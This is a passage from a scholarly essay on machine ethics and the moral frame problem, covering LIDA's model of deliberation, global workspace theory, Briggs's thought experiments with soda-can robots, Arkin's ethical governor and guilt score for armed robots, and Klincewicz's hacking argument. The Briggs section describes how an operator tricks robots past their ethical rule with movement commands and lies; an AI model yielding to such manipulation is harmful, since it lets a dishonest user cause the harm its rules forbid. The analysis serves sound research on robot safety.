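The philosopher Ronald de Sousa had proposed that emotions are nature's solution to the relevance problem. As Seager explains in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, emotions quickly and effortlessly focus our attention on the relevant features of our surroundings. A nurse alarmed by a patient's voice does not first have to work out that the voice is relevant. Feelings in LIDA therefore have a wider role than the simulated guilt Ronald Arkin designed for armed robots, which responds to harm already done.

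Emotions can also direct attention badly. Wallach and colleagues point out that an agent may develop negative feelings toward anyone outside its own group and so become prejudiced. A robot that had come to associate one patient with trouble might attend to the nuisance of her refusal and miss the reason for it. Wallach and colleagues also ask whether a number that represents a feeling can have the full import of a feeling in the body. For the competition between coalitions, though, it matters more whether the number is right, because an alarm that was too weak would lose to the deadline whether it was felt or simulated.

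### Copying Photoshop

Wallach and colleagues think people make almost all their decisions, including most moral ones, in a single cycle. Deliberation takes many cycles, and it usually begins because a situation seems new. In their main example, you have learned to use Photoshop at work and feel an urge to copy it onto your home computer.

They take their account of deliberation from William James, who in 1890 described deliberate choice as an exchange between proposers, objectors and supporters. In LIDA these are all attention codelets, and the exchange goes like this:

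1. A proposer wins the competition, so the idea of copying Photoshop comes to mind. This starts a timer and puts the proposal into working memory.
2. An existing association between copying and stealing calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal" from memory.
3. An objector forms a coalition around the thought that copying Photoshop would be stealing. When this coalition wins a later cycle, the timer stops and resets.
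4. A supporter brings up the fact that you would use the program for company work, and the timer starts again.
5. An objector brings up the personal projects you would also use it for, and the timer stops.

If the timer runs out before another objection appears, the agent will very probably copy the software.

The moral recognition happens in the second step. An agent that knew the rule against stealing but had never connected it with copying files would raise no objection on that ground, and if nothing else came to mind, it would copy Photoshop. LIDA thus explains how an agent can apply a moral association to a decision if it already has one. The agent can also refine such associations through experience. If it often applies the rule to software, it may form a new node, "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", with links to negative feelings. Eventually this node prevents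 the proposal from coming up.

The agent can also learn the opposite habit where it is harmless. Some licences allow a user to install a program both at work and at home, and an agent that often meets such licences can learn to copy the program in a single cycle. As a safeguard, Wallach and colleagues let an action become habitual in this way only if the agent has chosen it at least once after deliberating.

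This safeguard is weaker for the care robot, because novelty is a poor sign of moral significance. The robot may have deliberated about the patient's first refusal and reasonably decided to remind her again. By the fortieth refusal, reminding her again has become a habit. If she is refusing this time because of a stroke, the situation is new in the way that matters most, but the robot will detect this only if it perceives her slurred speech or drooping face. So LIDA's trigger for deliberation does not answer Wallach's later question about recognising ethically significant situations.

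### Running out of time

LIDA deals more fully with when to stop deliberating. A proposer, objector or supporter loses some activation each time it gets attention, which makes endless repetition less likely. The timer also runs for slightly less time after each restart. Another codelet can note a deadline and gain activation as the deadline approaches. Wallach and colleagues also planned a supervising process to end deliberations that went on too long, but they had not implemented it.

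These devices make it likely that the agent will act, but they don't ensure that it has dealt with the objections. Suppose the timer first runs for 2 seconds, each restart is a quarter shorter, and the objector always needs 1 second to get attention. The objector interrupts the first three countdowns, which last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 seconds. The fourth lasts 0.84 seconds, so the timer runs out and the agent copies Photoshop with the objection unanswered. Wallach and colleagues accept that time pressure can force an inadequate decision, and note that moral deliberation seldom disposes of every objection anyway. In their 2011 paper, they suggest that links to feelings such as shame or fear could keep the strongest constraints, such as the one against killing, too active for a proposal to override easily.

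After the agent acts, an expectation codelet compares the predicted result with the actual one, and the agent learns from any differences. A robot that expected a reminder to be harmless could therefore learn from seeing the patient cry. But the robot that wears down an anxious patient until she takes her pill would find no difference, because it predicted that she would take the pill and she did. It could learn something moral from the episode only if its prediction already included something about how she would feel.

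### Shanahan and Baars's argument

Murray Shanahan and Baars had made the bolder claim that global workspaces in general solve the relevance problem. They were arguing against Fodor, who had concluded that thinking cannot be a computation because a computation would have far too much to search.

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, first deny that a large store of beliefs is enough to make a search infeasible. In computer science, intractability depends on how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger, and for some kinds of search it grows very slowly. In a balanced, ordered tree of a billion items, a program can find any one of them in about 30 comparisons. Shanahan and Baars concede that brains plainly don't use such trees. They also allow that a relevant belief may be hidden among the unexamined consequences of other beliefs, but reply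 that people often miss those too. A theory still needs to explain how people find as much as they do.

Their own explanation is that no single process has to find what is relevant. They call the design of Dennett's robot absurd because it works through a long list one item at a time. On their account, an inkblot that resembles an elephant activates a specialist process that constantly checks for elephant shapes, so you don't have to ask whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on until you reach elephants. The specialist's result enters the workspace and is broadcast to every other process. Thousands of specialists can check for different things at once, while the results that win access to the workspace, one after another, form a single train of thought.

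Shanahan and Baars test the idea on analogy, which Fodor considered the clearest case of thinking that can draw on anything. The difficulty is finding a useful comparison among everything in memory. One computer model, MAC/FAC, first applies a crude filter to all the stored cases and then examines the best few carefully. If every stored case has its own matcher and all the matchers run at once, comparing a problem with a million cases takes no longer than comparing it with ten. They prefer a model called LISA, which searches memory in parallel but works out the details of a comparison one step at a time, as a global workspace would. They also acknowledge a less favourable model, ARCS, in which part of the work can grow with the square of the number of stored cases, so ten times as many cases could take a hundred times as long.

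This is a good reply to the claim that nothing could search a whole mind in time, but it does less to show that the search finds the right thing. In a footnote, Shanahan and Baars explain that each process could rate its own relevance, and the system would then select the highest rating. The processes would still have to judge relevance, as R2D1 did. Dividing that work among them saves time but doesn't make any process's rating more accurate.

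Rating what matters is usually harder than the inkblot example suggests. An elephant detector's rating can be based on how closely the blot resembles an elephant. But how much a patient's slurred speech matters depends on facts that a speech process can't detect, such as whether she spoke clearly yesterday, has just woken up or had a stroke years ago. The competition between coalitions gives the right result only if the activations already reflect such facts.

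A defender can reasonably answer that the ratings don't have to be right the first time. Once the workspace broadcasts the slurring, the system can recall that the patient spoke clearly at supper and raise the rating. If the workspace broadcasts something else first, it may broadcast the slurring in a later cycle. Wallach and colleagues describe a driver who checks the road, finds nothing to respond to, and can listen to the radio for the next few cycles. On this view, the activations only have to be good enough to bring up the important facts in time.

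How good that is depends on how many coalitions compete. Wallach and colleagues imagine thousands of codelets searching for morally relevant considerations. If these formed 1,000 coalitions and each got one turn, a full round would take 100 to 200 seconds at five to ten broadcasts a second. That is fast enough for deciding whether to copy Photoshop, but too slow if a patient is choking. Urgent facts therefore need activations high enough to put them near the front, and someone or something has to set those activations.

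### What Franklin's group built

LIDA was meant to learn such settings, but it could not yet do so. In 2010 Wallach and colleagues described four kinds of learning, three of which were at various stages of implementation. The fourth, attentional learning, would have adjusted the activation of attention codelets and created new ones, but it was "contemplated but not yet designed". As far as they knew, AI researchers had ignored the topic completely. Of the four kinds, attentional learning bears most directly on moral recognition, because attention codelets determine what gets into the competition.

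Wallach and colleagues had not designed the moral codelets either. They expected that some would have to respond to facial and vocal expressions, but did not know whether the rest would differ from codelets that search for ordinary facts. LIDA also had no theory of mind, and its developers had put off language until the rest of the model was running. Without codelets sensitive to other people's interests, a LIDA agent might act on its strongest impulse, which is why they call the model "morally neutral".

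They did have a place to put such codelets. A designer who realises that robots should notice embarrassment can add a codelet for it and leave the rest of the system alone, whereas MedEthEx was limited to its three duties. In 2011 Wallach and colleagues went further, claiming that no one has to specify in advance which considerations influence a situation. This is true if it means that designers don't need a complete list before they begin. But each codelet still searches for something in particular, and until attentional learning exists, a person has to decide what that is.

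LIDA grew out of IDA, a working program that found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty. Parts of LIDA were running by 2010, and the developers called the whole model computational because they had designed every module and most of the processes with implementation in mind. Each application would need its own sensors, actions and motivations, so nobody could build LIDA once and install it in a care robot. Neither the 2010 paper nor the 2011 paper reports a test in which a LIDA agent made a moral decision.

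Research on LIDA continued for more than a decade afterwards. *LIDA*, a 2014 paper by Franklin and three co-authors, argued that agents in the real world need a way to attend to the most salient part of a situation, and noted that few cognitive architectures had a general mechanism for this. Franklin's group also built simulated agents that reproduced the results of psychological experiments. These simulations are evidence about LIDA as a model of human attention, but an agent can match people's reaction times without noticing that anyone is upset. *A LIDA cognitive model tutorial*, by Franklin, Madl and colleagues, counted some seventy-five published papers on the model. *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition*, a 2023 dissertation by Kugele that Franklin supervised, credits many of the same researchers with contributions to LIDA.

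Engineers have also borrowed the pattern for purposes unrelated to ethics. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), processes that monitor a software system's health compete in parallel and broadcast the winning signal. The paper traces this arrangement to Baars and Franklin.

The wider effort to build moral reasoning into models of cognition has remained small. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Hajdas (2025) surveyed nine studies that had implemented some aspect of such reasoning. Each used a different architecture, so at most one used LIDA. The researchers had programmed a limited set of behaviours in advance.

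## Two test cases: a robot among soda cans and autonomous weapons

In 2012 Briggs, a researcher at Tufts University, isolated the problem of moral recognition by imagining a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner, which always returns the right verdict if it gets a correct description of the situation. The robot still has to produce that description from what it sees and knows. Briggs kept the ethics trivially easy by giving the reasoner a single rule, that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to your operator. If the robot breaks this rule, the fault must lie in the description.

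The robot is in a room with several towers of different colours and knows who owns each one. The operator owns all of them except the red one, whose owner is absent. Briggs invented the robots and the operator who outwits them, much as Dennett invented R1, and ran no trials. A thought experiment is enough for his main claim, because one believable case of a robot that misbehaves despite having a perfect reasoner shows that perfect reasoning does not guarantee good behaviour. It doesn't show how often such cases would occur.

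### "Go straight"

The first robot, M1, refuses when the operator tells it to knock down the red tower. The operator then turns M1 towards the tower with simple movement commands and tells it to go straight. M1 drives into the tower. It has a rule against knocking towers down, but it has no information connecting driving forward with knocking something down. R1 made the same mistake with the bomb.

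A programmer can add the missing connection. But the red tower may be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may topple into it, and each possibility needs another rule. The robot needs still more rules if it can move towers, throw things and repaint cans. Repainting is especially awkward because the robot identifies owners by colour. If it obeys an order to paint the red tower green, it may conclude that the tower now belongs to the operator. To avoid this, it has to know that painting changes a tower's colour but not its owner, which is the kind of fact McCarthy and Hayes did not want to have to write down.

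Briggs expects that if the programmers supply every rule that could matter, the robot will end up paralysed like R1D1 and R2D1, because it would have to work through a vast number of ways in which the operator might be tricking it. Even four movement commands can form 1,048,576 different sequences of ten commands. He worries that an armed robot might be computing how its own side could misuse it while the enemy attacks, and that officials would then prefer robots without ethical software.

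This is less convincing than M1's failure. The robot can wait for each command and simulate the next movement to see which towers would fall, instead of examining a million sequences in advance. One such simulation would replace many separate rules about hidden and toppling towers. The robot would still miss harm that takes several harmless-looking steps, such as moving the red tower to the edge of a table where the next person to pass will knock it off. The shortcut also requires a single outcome to look for, which a care robot doesn't have.

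### Lies and honest mistakes

The later robots understand speech. Briggs starts by assuming that the speaker is cooperating and doesn't say things he believes to be false, which suits most conversations between people and machines. GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", therefore accepts as true whatever the operator tells it. It refuses to knock down the red tower or drive into it. Then the operator says that its sensor is malfunctioning and the tower is really green, and GI-1 drives into it.

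GI-2 can test its sensors and gives their readings more weight than what people say, so this lie fails. The operator then claims that the owner gave him the red tower just before the experiment, and GI-2 knocks it down. Better sensors would not have prevented this, because ownership isn't visible. Robots will often have to rely on what people tell them about ownership, promises and consent.

The next model, GI/PS-1, is also a "paranoid skeptic". It accepts what the operator says until he orders something unethical, and after that it accepts nothing he says. The dishonest operator gives up, but honest users complain. One of them forgets which tower is which, gives a forbidden order by accident, and cannot correct the mistake because the robot no longer accepts any explanation.

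Briggs concludes that the robot has to distinguish deliberate wrongdoing from error. It would need to find out whether the operator knows the rule, whether he realises that his command will destroy the forbidden tower, and whether he still wants it done. It could point out that going straight would knock down the red tower. An honest operator would then apologise, but a dishonest one could lie again. Briggs admits that he has no full solution, but he sees promise in research on how doctors deal with addicts who want prescriptions for painkillers. The doctor has to work out which beliefs and intentions would best explain what the patient says.

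M1 fails because it does not foresee a consequence of its own action, while the three talking robots fail because they misjudge what a person believes or intends. Briggs treats foreseeing consequences and inferring people's beliefs and intentions as separate abilities, and he uses "frame problem" only for the difficulty with consequences. The GI-1 case supports this distinction, because the robot had already noticed the relevant fact, the tower's colour, and only had to decide whether to trust its camera or the operator.

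GI-2 is a less clear case. Before the operator tells it that the tower was a gift, he has ordered it to destroy the tower, tried to trick it with movement commands and lied about the colour. All of this is relevant to whether GI-2 should believe him, but GI-2 fails to connect it with his new claim. Finding the evidence to judge whether someone is lying can involve the relevance problem, because almost any information the robot has about a person might matter, though the judgment itself is not a frame problem.

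The reasoner may also have been imperfect. If a stranger said that an owner had given away some property, a careful person would ring the owner before destroying it. How sure one must be before risking harm is a moral question that Briggs's one rule doesn't settle, so GI-2 failed partly because its ethics were incomplete.

Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, shows how quickly such gaps appear. He starts with a robot that has recognised its situation, but whose usual action would be wrong. If a designer blocks that action, the robot may do nothing, which can also be wrong. If the designer forbids doing nothing as well, the robot may have no permitted option left. It could then choose whatever best serves its ordinary goals, but that may not be the least harmful option. Briggs could reasonably set these difficulties aside, but because he does, his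 example can't show how serious they are.

### Arkin's ethical governor

One of the systems Briggs had in mind was designed for armed robots by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Its central part, the ethical governor, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. According to Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the robot may fire only if the attack passes these checks:

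1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. The attack violates no prohibition in the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement.
3. At least one of the mission's rules requires the attack. It is not enough that the rules allow it.
4. Some combination of weapon and firing position keeps the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the target's military importance.

In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. The governor blocks the attack because one prohibition protects cultural landmarks and the cemetery counts as one. This is the right result, but the prohibition concerns the cemetery and not the funeral. If the mourners had gathered in an open field, the prohibition would not have applied, and the decision would have depended on the other rules and on whether the system recognised any civilians in the crowd.

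The governor reasons from statements such as "the target is near a medical facility", which another component derives from sensor readings and mission data. It is therefore much like Briggs's perfect reasoner, with a longer list of rules. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will eventually identify targets accurately, but acknowledge that in most situations they could not yet do so. They tested the governor only in simulation. The US Army Research Office funded Arkin's work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, but Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the system.

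### An override and a guilt score

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe another part of Arkin's design, the responsibility adviser. Before a mission, it checks the operator's training, explains in plain language each rule that requires the robot to use lethal force, and makes the operator accept each one. The operator then types his name to take responsibility. In a feasibility test, an experimenter posed as a new user, and the program correctly displayed the obligations and prohibitions for two missions. The test did not measure whether such advice changes what operators do.

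The adviser also manages overrides. An operator can stop an attack immediately. To make the robot fire when the governor has forbidden it, two people must enter separate codes, the operator must acknowledge each rule the override breaks, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overrides that permit firing and suggest that it may be wise to leave them out of the design.

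Briggs considers the override a pragmatic answer both to a governor that reaches the wrong verdict, which was Arkin's concern, and to a robot lost in its own inferences. He describes an operator who only has to enter credentials. Under the stricter procedure, the robot might finish deliberating before two people had agreed to overrule it. An override would also not help with M1, which never refuses the command to go straight and so gives nobody a reason to intervene. The dishonest operator would himself want to use the override, although the second code and the report might deter him.

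Arkin's other safeguard is simulated guilt. This is a number, and Arkin and colleagues do not claim that the robot feels anything. The number rises when people criticise the robot's conduct, or when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. Leaving out a threshold and a term for criticism, which play no part in their worked example, the increase is:

*guilt = a × (σ₁c₁ + σ₂c₂ + σ₃c₃ + σ₄c₄)*

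Here *c₁* is the number of friendly casualties and *c₂* the number of civilian casualties. The terms *c₃* and *c₄* measure civilian casualties and damage to buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed. Each *σ* is a weight, and *a* is smaller for more important missions.

In the example, a robot helicopter bombs a target after predicting no civilian harm, but the bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The robot's score rises by 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100. This switches off its bombs, so it uses missiles for its next attack. When that attack also kills more civilians than predicted, the score reaches the maximum and all weapons stay off until the operator overrides the restriction or people review the mission. Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the mechanism.

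The two deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 points. The rest comes from harm beyond what the robot had expected and allowed for. If it had correctly predicted the deaths and the damage and accepted them as proportionate, its guilt would have risen by 1.5 at most. If the mission were important enough to make *a* 0.5, the same unexpected harm would add only 38.5. The score therefore reflects how badly the robot has misjudged its attacks far more than how much harm it has done.

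This fits Briggs's interpretation. He calls the mechanism rudimentary but sees it as a less demanding alternative to a full diagnosis, since the robot becomes more cautious without having to work out what went wrong. He suggests treating the score as the robot's trust in its own moral competence, and adding a measure of its trust in the operator to determine how hard it should look for tricks. That would treat honest users better than GI/PS-1's sudden switch to disbelief. But guilt follows the harm, so it might protect the next tower only after M1 has knocked down the red one, and only if M1 recognises, or someone tells it, that it did wrong.

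In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to extend this work to emotions such as compassion and empathy in robots that look after old people. Such a robot would have the same difficulty as M1, because it can adjust its behaviour to a patient's distress only if it detects that distress.

### Klincewicz's argument from hacking

Arkin thought that robots with a governor could behave better in war than soldiers, who may be exhausted, frightened or angry. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz replied that the software required for this would create a new danger. The argument in Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, has four premises:

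1. To act ethically in war, a weapon must find the relevant consequences of an attack in time, which requires at least an approximate solution to the frame problem. It must also represent what it sees, for instance as a civilian or as a fighter in disguise.
2. Any software that can do this will be enormously complex.
3. Complex software has more bugs, and hackers can exploit bugs to take control of a weapon.
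4. The harm that hijacked weapons could do outweighs the benefit of having weapons that obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers.

He concludes that nobody should deploy such weapons, even if someone manages to develop them.

Klincewicz supports the first premise with Dennett's robots. A weapon that examined every possible consequence would sit idle like R1D1, and one that did not would act rashly like R1. The first danger doesn't really apply to Arkin's governor, which checks each attack against a limited list of rules rather than deducing everything that might follow. But the governor could still act rashly, because a bomb that destroys a bridge may cut a village off from its only hospital, and a governor that checks only the blast area will miss this. However, Arkin compared the weapon with human soldiers, who also overlook things, so it would only have to recognise such consequences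 about as well as they do.

The premise about complexity reflects how Klincewicz expected engineers to solve the problem. He imagined many search algorithms, each designed for one type of situation, such as a hostage crisis or enemy fighters in a dense forest. He says in a note that he does not explicitly consider machine-learning solutions. A system that learns from data may need much less hand-written code, so evidence about bugs in complex programs doesn't directly apply to it. It may have other weaknesses, though, because an enemy can look for inputs that fool it, much as the operator found words that fooled GI-1.

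Klincewicz has good reason to say that complex programs tend to have more bugs and that some bugs let intruders in. His military examples are less apt. Militants in Iraq recorded the video from Predator drones, but watching a drone's video is not the same as controlling it, and the Predator had a remote pilot and no ethical governor. The recordings are evidence that the drones' communications were insecure, but an autonomous weapon might need less communication. Klincewicz accepts that a weapon closed to outside signals would be difficult or even impossible to hijack. He objects that it would be useful only on stable and predictable battlefields, and that removing people from the decision would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for the deaths of innocent people.

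The last premise depends on comparing risks, and Klincewicz acknowledges that he assumes the result. If, for example, replacing soldiers with these weapons prevented 10 unlawful deaths a year and a hijacking would cause 500, the weapons would save lives on balance as long as the chance of a hijacking was below 2 per cent a year. Nobody knows the real figures, so his conclusion that militaries should never deploy such weapons is stronger than his premises support. But he shows that anyone who defends autonomous weapons as more law-abiding than soldiers has to count the risk of losing control of them.

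### Narrow missions

One could also resist the first premise by giving the weapon a narrower job. Klincewicz himself mentions open desert and open water as predictable enough for a sealed weapon. Arkin and colleagues already require people to confirm the attack zones and target types before a mission, which reduces how much the robot has to consider.

Klincewicz uses another of Arkin's simulated missions to answer a related objection, that simple rules and better computer vision would be enough. A drone finds an enemy convoy in an approved zone, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The zone and the type of target are settled in advance, but the description assumes that the drone has correctly identified the convoy, the buildings and the taxi, and that it can work out what matters about them, such as whether anyone is in the taxi.

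A narrow mission helps if it keeps out the situations a robot would struggle to recognise. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching across empty sea needs to recognise little. Restricting a robot to a zone on a map helps less, because refugees can walk into the zone and a driver in the convoy can get out with his hands up. Arkin's rules protect fighters who have surrendered only if the robot recognises the surrender. An anti-personnel mine has about the narrowest job of any weapon, yet people object to it because it cannot tell a soldier from a child. Klincewicz's first premise is therefore strong for robots that would replace soldiers in a town and weak for the gun at sea.

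Arkin later returned to the convoy in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written with Wagner and other researchers from Penn State and Lockheed Martin. They propose simulating many variants of such a mission and scoring a weapon's readiness from the mission's ethical difficulty, the weapon's capabilities and its behaviour in the simulations. They also want to give credit for going beyond the law, for example by looking for an alternative to attacking child soldiers when the law would permit an attack. The paper describes a method still under development and reports no scores. Testing many variants is better than testing a single scripted scene, since moving the taxi or the hospital may expose a failure the designers had not foreseen. But the designers also decide what can vary, and if they vary only the positions of vehicles and buildings, none of the simulations will test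 how the weapon responds to a funeral.

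## Why recognition was judged harder than choosing an ethical theory

M1 knocked over the red tower although its ethical reasoner was perfect, but a case like that doesn't show that recognition is harder than choosing an ethical theory. That conclusion is easy to confuse with two weaker claims: that a machine needs recognition as well as a theory, and that machine ethicists neglected recognition. Both could be true even if recognition were the easier task. A care robot needs a charged battery as much as it needs ethics, although charging a battery is easier, and people neglect easy problems as well as hard ones.

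### Who claimed what

Briggs argued for the two weaker claims. He called ethical reasoning necessary but not sufficient, and wrote that machine ethicists had not yet tackled "head on" the problem of giving a reasoner correct input. He thought a solution to that problem might be far off, but he did not estimate how long it would take to settle on a theory. He only stipulated a perfect reasoner, so his argument is not evidence that one would be easy to build.

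In his 2013 slides, Wallach paired framing with a second hard problem, the implementation of norms, but did not rank the two. Designers face implementation after they have chosen norms, so even a ranking would not have shown whether he thought recognition was harder than deciding between Kant and Bentham.

In his 2009 article, Wallach offered an explanation of the neglect. He thought philosophers' "excessive stress" on moral reasoning had contributed to a fragmented understanding of how people make moral decisions. We take for granted the abilities that support our reasoning, but an engineer has to build each of them.

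Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, come closer to a direct comparison because they hold the ethics fixed. They start from "do no harm", a principle that hardly anyone in health care disputes, and ask what is still difficult. The robot has to detect the dangers around it, and its designers have to decide which harms it must avoid and how far its responsibility extends. A lot of work therefore remains after people agree on a principle, but they do not compare it with the work of reaching agreement, which they avoided by picking an uncontroversial principle.

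Other writers name both kinds of difficulty. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, Moor (2006) mentions the lack of a unified ethical theory, the limits of machine learning, and the difficulty of giving machines the common sense to interpret harm in the real world. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage argues that machine ethics cannot guarantee ethical behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the computational limits of machines, and the complexity of the world.

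Dennett (1986) gives the plainest ranking in *The Moral First Aid Manual*, a lecture delivered two years after he published his robot stories. It concerns people rather than machines. He considers a standard test for ethical theories, in which you are out walking and hear a drowning man cry for help. Most theories pass easily. Dennett calls this "the easy problem" because the decision comes "already well-framed", and he calls getting from our actual lives to a decision as clear as that one "the hard problem". Every day, he says, a thousand such cries reach us, with ample instructions for helping. In a footnote he links this to the frame problem. He thinks moral philosophers who assume that good habits of thought will simply do their job are as complacent as the epistemologists who overlooked the frame problem.

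Dennett's wording is strong, but he is comparing framing a decision with making it afterwards. He does not think that choosing a theory is easy. In the same lecture he points out that no ethical theory is as widely accepted as astronomy, and that nobody has a workable procedure for calculating what to do. The claim that recognition is harder than choosing a theory therefore goes further than his.

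Dennett's main example shows how hard a decision can be even when nobody disputes the standard. A philosophy department has to award a fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country, and 250,000 people apply. The department has all their dossiers and owes each applicant equal consideration. At an hour per dossier, reading them would keep 125 people busy for a year of 2,000 working hours. Dennett's colleagues tend to suggest a crude first cut, based on grades or even the weight of the dossier, followed by a lottery to choose 50 or 100 finalists, whose dossiers a committee would read carefully. If the first cut leaves 10,000 people, including the best candidate, a lottery for 100 places will still eliminate that candidate 99 times out of 100.

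The department has the right standard and all the information, but it will almost certainly miss what it is looking for because there is too much to read. Unlike the department, a care robot may not be able to tell what kind of fact matters.

### The argument reconstructed

Dennett, Wallach and Briggs each supply parts of an argument that recognition is the harder task, but none of them sets it out in full. This is a reconstruction:

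1. Every ethical theory needs a description of the situation in moral terms before anyone can apply it.
2. No finite list of features yields such a description in every situation.
3. Whether a feature counts, and in which direction, depends on which other features are present.
4. A correct theory cannot repair a wrong description.
5. Every case requires recognition, whereas ethical theories conflict only in some.

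If all this is true, a designer who had solved recognition could often get a machine to act well without knowing which ethical theory was correct. Finding the correct theory would still leave the designer with the difficult task of recognition in every case.

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on the fifth premise. Suppose a care robot meets 1,000 morally significant situations and the main theories conflict in 50 of them. If the theories are right wherever they agree, a robot that described every situation perfectly but followed the wrong theory would act wrongly at most 50 times. A robot that followed the correct theory but misdescribed one situation in ten could act wrongly 100 times. Recognition would then be the larger source of error, but not necessarily the harder problem. If engineers could easily halve the misdescriptions twice, only 25 would be left, while the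 50 conflicts might remain unresolved for centuries.

### A request for secrecy

The premise about context draws on the most philosophical work. Moral particularists hold that a fact may count in favour of an action in one situation and against the same kind of action in another, so no exceptionless principle can state what that fact contributes. Generalists think such principles exist, even if they are complicated.

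Suppose the patient tells the care robot something and asks it not to tell her daughter. If she is planning a surprise party, her request is a reason to keep quiet. If she has been saving up sleeping pills in a drawer, the same request is a reason to speak, because it suggests she expects her daughter to stop her. But if she is hiding the pills because her daughter has been stealing them, the request is again a reason to keep quiet. Each new fact reverses the significance of the request, though the patient's words are the same.

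A generalist with a view like Ross's can say instead that her request always counts somewhat in favour of silence, but that the danger to her life outweighs it when she is hoarding pills for herself. The request is also evidence of that danger. This may well be the better account, but it makes little difference to the robot, which still has to find out about the pills before it can tell what to do about the request. The argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody can judge how a feature bears on the decision without looking at the other features.

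The dispute matters more for how much a designer has to write down. If 30 yes-or-no features each count independently, 30 weights are enough. If any two features can modify each other, the designer also needs a weight for each of the 435 pairs. If every combination can matter in its own way, there are more than a billion combinations to cover. Particularists needn't believe that morality is that irregular, but on their view a designer has no guarantee that the 465 weights for single features and pairs will be enough.

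Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, connect this dispute with the frame problem. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as the manipulation of mental representations according to rules that a programmer could write down, and the frame problem has been a persistent obstacle to this approach. Horgan and Timmons believe its lessons about human thought support the claims that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematise what morality requires and that people can master morality anyway.

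The first claim would help to show that recognition is hard, but the argument for it is open to question. Exceptionless moral rules might exist even if people don't think by applying them, just as a child can catch a ball without solving the equations that describe its flight. Horgan and Timmons also reason from the frame problem to a view of morality, so using that view to show that the moral frame problem is hard risks circularity unless the view has independent support, such as cases like the request for secrecy.

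Their second claim is a reason for optimism about machines, because if people master morality without exceptionless principles, a machine might too. The lack of such principles would stop only designers who tried to write them all down.

### What a theory already settles

Defenders of an ethical theory can object that it already settles what kinds of facts are relevant. A utilitarian looks for effects on well-being, and a nurse who accepts "do no harm" looks for harm. Recognition would then be ordinary fact-finding.

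The usual reply is the utilitarians' own distinction between a standard of right action and a method of deciding. In the subtitle of his 1971 paper *Act-Utilitarianism*, R. Eugene Bales asks which of these utilitarianism is meant to explain. According to *How We Decide in Moral Situations*, utilitarians had so many problems with deliberation that, led by Bales, they more or less gave up on offering guidance about it. If they were right to give up, a designer can accept utilitarianism and still have no method for finding the effects that matter.

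Dennett makes a similar point against John Stuart Mill. Critics had objected that nobody has time to calculate consequences before acting. Mill replied that sailors don't have time to calculate the Nautical Almanac either, so they take it to sea already calculated. The almanac's tables let a sailor work out where the sun, moon and planets will be at any second of the coming year. Dennett answers that utilitarians have never produced anything like it. People have rules of thumb, but nobody has derived them from utilitarianism.

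Dennett also doubts that anyone could calculate the entries. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down. Dennett wrote that seven years later we still had no idea whether to count this among the good things that have happened or the bad. A chess program can value a move by looking ahead to checkmate and working backwards, but life has no comparable end point.

Even so, the objection is partly right, because some apparent failures of recognition are gaps in the ethical theory. An injection hurts, and a robot has to treat the pain either as a harm or as an acceptable part of treatment. Hutler and colleagues interpret "do no harm" as advising against a risky operation to save a limb, even though the operation would greatly benefit the patient if it succeeded. A surgeon who rejects this advice may agree with them about every fact of the case but disagree about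 ethics. If a robot goes wrong because nobody decided whether a painful injection counts as harm, better perception would not have helped. Noticing that a patient is about to fall is a clearer case of recognition. Of the three tasks that Hutler and colleagues describe, detecting dangers belongs mainly to recognition, while deciding which harms count and how far a robot is responsible belongs mainly to ethical theory.

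Moral ideas can also help people notice what matters in a situation. Dennett lists phrases such as "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise", and suggests studying how these traditional formulas direct attention and shape moral imagination. Someone brought up on Kant may be quicker to notice that he is about to use a friend merely as a means. Choosing a theory and recognising what matters therefore partly overlap, which makes it harder to rank them by difficulty.

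The premise that a correct theory cannot repair a wrong description does not show which problem is harder either, because the reverse is also true. A robot that understood the patient thoroughly but judged its actions only by the number of pills swallowed would use that understanding to bully her into taking them. The premise also needs qualifying, because a good theory may condemn recklessness. A machine that followed such a theory would have to check its description before doing anything irreversible, and would catch some of its mistakes.

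### When designers supply the frame

A finite list of features is enough for the many useful machines that need only operational morality. Similarly, Hutler and colleagues point out that nobody expects even a well-trained search-and-rescue dog to decide which of two people to save first. They would leave tasks to trained people when the ethics are too complex for a robot to handle.

In a small enough domain, choosing an ethical theory can be harder than recognition. A bedside dispenser that releases a painkiller every six hours only has to recognise the time. But before its designers can set the timer, they have to decide whether it should refuse a competent adult who is in pain after five hours. Thoughtful people will disagree about how to weigh her right to decide against the risk to her health.

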